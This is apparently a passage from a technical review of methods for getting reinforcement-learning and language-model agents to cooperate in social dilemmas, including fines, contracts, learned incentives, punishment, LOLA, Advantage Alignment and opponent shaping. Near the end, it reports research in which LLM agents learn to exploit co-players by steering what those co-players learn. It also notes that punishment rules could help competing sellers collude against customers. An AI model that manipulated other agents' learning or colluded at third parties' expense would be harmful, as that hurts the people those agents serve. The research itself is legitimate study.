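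In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 5β, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if β is at least 0.4, which is equivalent to the threshold w = 2/3. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium for any α and β, because an agent that cooperates with a defector earns 0 and also ends up with less than the defector. Inequity aversion therefore turns the game into a stag hunt, and whether agents cooperate depends on where they start. Unlike an agent trained on the summed reward, an inequity-averse agent doesn't keep cooperating with a defector.

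Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, expresses concern for others as an angle. At 0°, an agent cares only about its own reward, and at 45° it weights its own and its co-player's rewards equally. With two agents, w is the tangent of the angle, so the prisoner's dilemma thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 correspond to about 14° and 34°. McKee and colleagues used this measure in 2020 to study reinforcement learning agents with different social preferences.

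In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) take the logarithm of each agent's expected reward before mixing. An extra apple then counts for more if it goes to an agent that expects few. With weight α on co-players, an agent that expects 10 apples gives an effective weight of 2α to a co-player that expects 5, and α/2 to a co-player that expects 20.

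The threshold for cooperation depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Xu and colleagues' formula for the prisoner's dilemma is α = (log T − log R)/(log R − log S), which is undefined when S = 0. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of 0.29, and adding 10 gives 0.55. The threshold for the ordinary mixture is 2/3 in both cases.

Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up and compared full sharing with and without logarithms. With the ordinary sum, agents collected about 40 apples per episode, and only two of the seven learned to pick. With logarithms, they collected about 120 and divided them much more evenly. Among the weights tested with logarithms, 0.7 gave the most apples and full sharing the fewest. However, the agents trained for only 300,000 steps, compared with 160 million in Radke and colleagues' Cleanup experiments. The results are therefore better evidence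 of how quickly agents learn from each reward than of how they would behave after longer training.

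## Changing the game or the learning rule when rewards stay separate

When agents belong to different owners, no single designer can make them all train on a mixed or shared reward. The owners can still change the game by adding payments or penalties for particular actions. This can remove a poor equilibrium, but someone has to enforce the new rules. An owner can also change how its own agent learns, so that the agent accounts for its influence on what co-players learn. This needs no enforcement, but it affects only which of the game's existing equilibria the agents reach.

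### Fines and binding contracts

Suppose an outside enforcer imposes a fine f for every defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The row agent's reward becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 − f | 1 − f |

Cooperating is better against a defector if f is above 1, and against a cooperator if f is above 2. A fine of more than 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant, meaning it is better whatever the co-player does, and mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. In general, the fine has to exceed both T − R and P − S. A fine between 1 and 2 removes fear but not greed, so unless agents randomise, the only equilibria have one cooperator and one defector.

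If the co-player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns f − 1 − p more than defecting. When f is above 2, this difference is positive for every p, so ordinary independent learners reach mutual cooperation from any starting point, after which nobody pays the fine.

The fine has to be larger if the enforcer makes mistakes. If it catches half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 4. If it also fines a tenth of cooperators, the fine has to exceed 5, and each cooperator loses more than 0.5 per round on average.

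Agents can also create a penalty themselves by signing a contract, a binding agreement to make payments that depend on their actions. Suppose they agree that an agent that defects on a cooperator pays the cooperator t. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 5 − t instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns t instead of 0. Cooperation is dominant if t is above 2, the same threshold as for the fine, but the money stays with the agents.

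Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add contracts to Markov games in which every agent sees the full state. They prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible welfare if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if its policies are still an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats.

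The prisoner's dilemma shows why this is plausible. Without a contract, each agent expects to earn 1. If one agent proposes a contract that leads to mutual cooperation, the other gains by signing. If a contract led to a welfare of less than 6, the proposer could offer a different one that was better for itself and still acceptable to the other agent.

High welfare doesn't guarantee a fair division. The proposer could add a signing fee of 1.9, which would give it 4.9 and leave the other agent with 1.1. The other agent would still do better by signing. Owners with different ideas of fairness might also fail to agree on any contract.

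The theorem is about equilibria, but the agents still have to learn them. An agent can't tell what a contract is worth until both agents have learned how to act under it, and there may be many contracts to try. Christoffersen and colleagues discuss such practical problems and propose a training method, MOCA, that led to high welfare in their experiments. Outside a simulation, contracts also need an enforcer that can observe the relevant actions, such as how much each party catches under a contract against overfishing.

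### Paying co-players to cooperate

An agent can also offer payments without a contract. Suppose agent 1 defects in the prisoner's dilemma but pays agent 2 1.1 for cooperating. Agent 2 earns 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and agent 1 earns 5 − 1.1 = 3.9. Both agents earn more than under mutual defection, but welfare is 5 instead of the 6 they would reach by both cooperating. Agent 1 has no reason to cooperate as well, because it would then earn only 3.

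An agent that pays others to cooperate has to keep paying for as long as they cooperate, even though in any single round it would earn more by keeping the money. A fine costs nothing once it deters defection.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduces LIO, a method in which each agent learns how much reward to give others for their actions. In Cleanup, the agents divided into harvesters and cleaners, and by the end of training only the harvesters were giving rewards to the cleaners. The researchers also paired a harvester with scripted partners to test which actions it rewarded. At several points in training, it gave significantly more reward to a partner that cleared waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed.

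*D3C* (2020) points out that LIO is hard to use among agents with different owners, because each agent needs access to every other agent's policy, payment rule and return to improve its own payments. Competing companies are unlikely to share these, and the requirement also makes LIO difficult to scale.

The evidence from Cleanup is also weaker than it looks. The test used a restricted version of the game, where apples grew back quickly and agents could face in only one direction. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm failed to reach the highest welfare in the LIO experiments, but a similar algorithm reached it in the *D3C* experiments. Agents in this version may therefore be able to cooperate without giving each other rewards.

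### Incentives that adjust to the rewards

If every reward in the prisoner's dilemma increases tenfold, the fine has to exceed 20 instead of 2, even though greed and fear still hold. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, argue that most existing methods have this weakness. In MATE, for example, agents exchange tokens whose fixed value has to be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. A token worth 1 is therefore enough for the usual payoffs here, but not for payoffs ten times as large. Learned incentives can fail too. LIO agents cooperated at a high rate in a prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, but cooperation deteriorated when Altmann and colleagues rescaled the payoffs.

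Their own method, DRIVE, bases incentives on the differences between agents' rewards. At each time step, the agents do the following:

1. An agent whose latest outcome was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current training epoch and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its own reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward.

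Suppose one agent has defected on a cooperator throughout an epoch, so the defector earns 5 per round and the cooperator averages 0. The defector sends 5, and the cooperator sends back 0 − 5 = −5. This swaps their rewards for training, giving the defector 0 and the cooperator 5. Cooperation is now dominant, because it earns 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 1 against a defector. The same is true in every prisoner's dilemma, whatever the scale of the rewards, because R > S and T > P.

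DRIVE penalizes an occasional defection much less. If the co-player has averaged almost 3, a defector that earns 5 gets back a difference of about −2 and ends up with almost 3, about the same as if it had cooperated. Altmann and colleagues use averages so that DRIVE responds to systematic exploitation rather than to single noisy outcomes.

The DRIVE paper proves that the method aligns incentives with mutual cooperation in the general prisoner's dilemma, but not that learning converges to it. The analysis assumes that any change in the rewards is the same for every agent. If one company measures its agent's reward in pounds and another in pence, the differences between their rewards are meaningless. DRIVE also depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly and training on the adjusted ones. Unless real money changes hands, an owner can ignore the exchange and train its agent on the original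 reward.

### Punishment and who pays for it

Agents can punish each other without an outside enforcer, but punishing usually lowers the punisher's own reward. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game where five agents can each contribute 1 to a pot, which is tripled and split equally among them. An agent that contributes gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4, while each of the other four agents gains 0.6.

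Suppose an agent can give up 0.7 of its own reward to reduce a defector's reward by 0.7. The defector saved only 0.4 by not contributing, so it would contribute if it expected this punishment. Each of its four co-players would then gain 0.6 per round, but only the punisher would have given up 0.7. Every agent therefore does best if someone else punishes. This is a free-rider problem like the original one, and if all the agents wait for each other, nobody punishes.

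In Tang and colleagues' method, APC, agents punish defection according to a built-in rule rather than choosing whether to punish. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would reduce the agent's own reward the most. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than a uniform choice would. A formula then sets the fine, which is larger for worse defections. The probability of punishing starts at 1 and falls if punishment repeatedly fails to reduce defection.

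They prove that agents learn to contribute if each co-player fines a defector more than 0.1, since four such fines exceed the 0.4 that the defector saves by not contributing. The punisher's cost cancels out of the proof because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes. A self-interested owner would want its agent to save that cost by punishing less, but the agent can't do so. The proof assumes that agents will pay for punishment, so it doesn't solve the free-rider problem.

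The cost of punishing did matter in the experiments. With a fine of 0.2, all agents contributed only if that cost was at most 0.4. With a fine of at least 0.3, they contributed at every cost tested, up to 1.4.

APC also did well in four grid games. In Foraging, which has 12 agents, the group earned a total of 439, compared with 61 when APC used an untrained network to identify defection. Keeping the probability of punishment at 1 barely changed the total, because the agents soon learned not to defect. The adaptive probability helped against scripted co-players that kept defecting, because it stopped agents from giving up reward for punishment that had no effect.

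The totals include only rewards from the environment, so they leave out both the fines and the reward that agents lose by punishing others. Tang and colleagues also set the fine by hand for each game, at between 0.4 and 2.1, so APC probably has the weakness that Altmann and colleagues describe.

Several of the methods compared with APC let agents choose punishment as an ordinary action, and most of these agents failed to learn to use it effectively. Rewarding agents for punishing can make things worse. The CNM method gives agents extra reward for punishing according to group norms, and in a coin-collecting game its agents came to punish every action and never learned to collect coins.

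APC could also punish behaviour that is good for welfare, because it treats harm to the punisher as defection. If two competing sellers used it, each might punish the other for cutting prices, which would help them collude at their customers' expense.

### LOLA: allowing for a co-player's next update

An independent learner computes its gradient as if its co-player's policy were fixed. With opponent shaping, an agent instead accounts for how its behaviour changes what its co-players learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced this approach with the LOLA algorithm in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

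Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected reward when the two policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner follows ∇₁V₁, the gradient with respect to its own parameters. LOLA assumes that agent 2 is about to take one ordinary learning step,

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where η is agent 2's step size, and maximises what agent 1 will earn after that step. If the step is small, this is approximately

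V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Agent 1 can influence Δθ₂, because agent 2's gradient depends on θ₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as constant, gives the direction in which agent 1 moves:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much a change in agent 2's policy helps agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns.

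In the stag hunt, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of hunting stag, the ordinary slope for agent 1 is 3p₂ − 2. Raising p₂ increases agent 1's reward at a rate of 1 + 3p₁, and raising p₁ increases agent 2's slope at a rate of 3. The LOLA slope is therefore

3p₂ − 2 + 3η(1 + 3p₁).

At p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, this equals −0.5 + 7.5η. Two LOLA agents that start by choosing at random therefore learn to hunt stag if η is above 1/15, while ordinary learners with the same start end up hunting hare.

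LOLA doesn't help in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The more often an agent cooperates there, the more its co-player gains by defecting, so the second term pushes the agent further towards defection. In the repeated game, however, an agent can make its cooperation depend on what its co-player did, and the more it does so, the more the co-player gains from cooperating. As explained earlier, ordinary learners have no incentive to become more responsive when they start at random. LOLA provides one, because greater responsiveness shifts the co-player's next update towards cooperation.

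Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and usually learned something like tit-for-tat. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. Separate tests that mixed the two kinds of learner gave these rewards for the row agent:

| | Co-player is an ordinary learner | Co-player uses LOLA |
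|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns more with LOLA whichever method its co-player uses, so each agent's owner has a reason to adopt it without any agreement. When a LOLA agent plays an ordinary learner, it earns more than its co-player (−1.28 compared with −1.54), though both earn more than two ordinary learners do when they play each other.

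A LOLA agent needs to know or estimate its co-player's reward function and policy parameters. In a coin-collecting game, LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Those that estimated the parameters from behaviour did so about 60% of the time, and ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that LOLA's extra term can be non-zero at a point where ordinary learning would have settled, so LOLA agents may move away from it. LOLA is also hard to apply to language models because, according to Piche and colleagues, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters.

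### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed a cheaper form of opponent shaping. It uses advantages, which measure how much better a joint action is for an agent than the average outcome it expects in that state. Ordinary policy-gradient methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely. With two agents, Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

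A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The parts are:

- **A₁(t)** is the agent's own current advantage, which an ordinary learner would use alone.
- **The sum in brackets** adds up the agent's past advantages, with more weight on recent ones. It is positive if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far.
- **A₂(t)** is the co-player's current advantage, which is positive if the latest joint action was good for the co-player.
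- **β** sets the strength of the extra term, and **γ** is the discount factor.

The extra term multiplies the agent's past advantages by the co-player's current one, so its effect depends on both signs:

| Agent's past advantages | Action that helps the co-player | Action that hurts the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | becomes more likely | becomes less likely |
| Mostly negative | becomes less likely | becomes more likely |

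This is reciprocity. Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and defecting now has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −3 for its co-player. If the agent's advantage in the only previous round was 2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × (−3) = −2.43. Adding the agent's current advantage of 1 gives −1.43, so defecting becomes less likely. If the previous advantage was −2, the total is 3.43, and defecting becomes more likely than under ordinary learning.

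Duque and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that each agent learns to maximise its own reward and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), which favours actions with high Q-values. When the co-player does something that helps agent 1, agent 1 benefits if the co-player does it again. The co-player will do it more often if its Q-value for that action rises, and that value includes later rewards, which agent 1 can still affect. Agent 1 should therefore help the co-player in later steps. By the same reasoning, if the co-player's action hurt agent 1, agent 1 should make the later steps worse for the co-player.

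They also prove that the extra term does not move agents away from a Nash equilibrium, even a poor one. For example, if two agents always defect, nothing turns out better or worse than expected, so every advantage is zero and so is the extra term.

Like other forms of reciprocity, the rule relies on memory. If an agent can't observe earlier rounds of a repeated game, its past advantages average zero, so the extra term cancels out over many games.

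With more than two agents, the version of the rule in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sums the extra terms for all co-players. Each term contains the same sum of the agent's own past advantages, so if one co-player harms the agent, the rule encourages retaliation against all of them equally. This brings back the credit assignment problem, since the agent's reward doesn't show which co-player was responsible.

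Even so, Duque and colleagues got good results with seven agents in a version of Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two agents that overharvested. The score was 0 for random play and 1 for a baseline agent trained to exploit the situation. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. However, they followed the rules of a contest and tested the best of ten training runs, so the result doesn't show how reliably the method works.

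### Advantage Alignment in language models

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same three games in which individual rewards had led to greedy play. These agents trained against copies of themselves, and in about half the games the copies included earlier versions.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the alignment term earned 2.96 per round, just below the 3 for constant mutual cooperation. When Piche and colleagues removed only that term, the agents earned 1.0, the reward for mutual defection.

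The two negotiation games gave the following average rewards per round, with the first-named agent's reward first:

| Pair of agents | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment, same | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
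| Advantage Alignment, unconditional cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Against a greedy agent, an Advantage Alignment agent earned 0.5 less than another greedy agent would in the first game and 1.3 less in the second. Unconditional cooperators earned 14.2 and 10.0 less. The Advantage Alignment agents therefore resisted exploitation with little loss of reward. They also earned much more when playing each other than greedy agents did.

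They also exploited unconditional cooperators, most clearly in Split No-Comm. The update rule doesn't prevent this, since it still includes the agent's own advantage, and a co-player that never retaliates gives the agent no reason to stop.

The alignment term alone was not enough in the harder games. Without the earlier versions as training partners, agents in Split No-Comm earned 82.7, about the same as greedy agents. In Trust-and-Split, agents earned only 27.0 without a baseline that compares games with the same random hands.

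A new model that trained on its own reward against the frozen agents learned to cooperate. Unlike the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, it found no way to exploit its opponents. Simply instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced reciprocal behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliable cooperation in the negotiation games.

For agents with different owners, the main obstacle is that the rule requires the co-player's advantages during training, though not afterward. A company could avoid asking its rivals for them by training its agent against copies of itself, as Piche and colleagues did, but it would have to guess the real partners' rewards. The tests also paired trained agents only with agents from the same numbered run, so they don't show whether agents trained separately by two companies would cooperate. Disagreement over fair outcomes can cause problems between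 such agents.

All three games have only two players, and even then training was not reliable: two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. Piche and colleagues also had to choose β for each game. If β was too small, the agents tended to become greedy. If it was too large, they could increase the extra term by making their own advantages negative, which defeats the purpose of training.

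The method also failed with another model family, Olmo3, in Trust-and-Split. In all three runs, the model's choices became much more random after about 400 training steps, and its outputs became malformed. These runs used the same prompt and settings as the Qwen runs, so the failure may be due to a lack of tuning.

### ShapeLLM: shaping for exploitation or cooperation

An agent that can influence what its co-player learns can also use that influence to exploit the co-player. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, show this with their ShapeLLM method. They paired two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. One was an ordinary learner that updated its policy after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and trained on its total reward across all of them, so it could learn to give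 up reward early if this changed the co-player's later behaviour.

The shaper's prompt contained the latest pair of actions and a count of how often each outcome had occurred. The shaper didn't need its co-player's parameters, rewards or advantages, so this method is much easier than LOLA or Advantage Alignment to use against another company's agent.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each earned 1.00 per round, the reward for mutual defection. A shaper earned 3.96, while its co-player earned 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

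The exploited co-player was not at an equilibrium, because it could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. It had learned a policy that earned it less than mutual defection would have. The retraining test could reveal this, and so could trying a policy that always defects.

The same method led to cooperation in the stag hunt, where the shaper's interests matched its co-player's. About 90% of runs with two ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, both agents learned to hunt stag and earned 3.96 each.

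Garcia Segura and colleagues also got cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by changing the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. The ordinary learner then earned 2.86 per round, compared with 1.00 without a shaper. When they instead trained the shaper on the sum of both rewards, it cooperated but its co-player defected, as would be expected when one agent cooperates whatever the other does.

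These experiments used one small model and two-by-two games in which each action was a single word or letter. They don't show whether shaping would be as effective between larger models that can negotiate in ordinary language.
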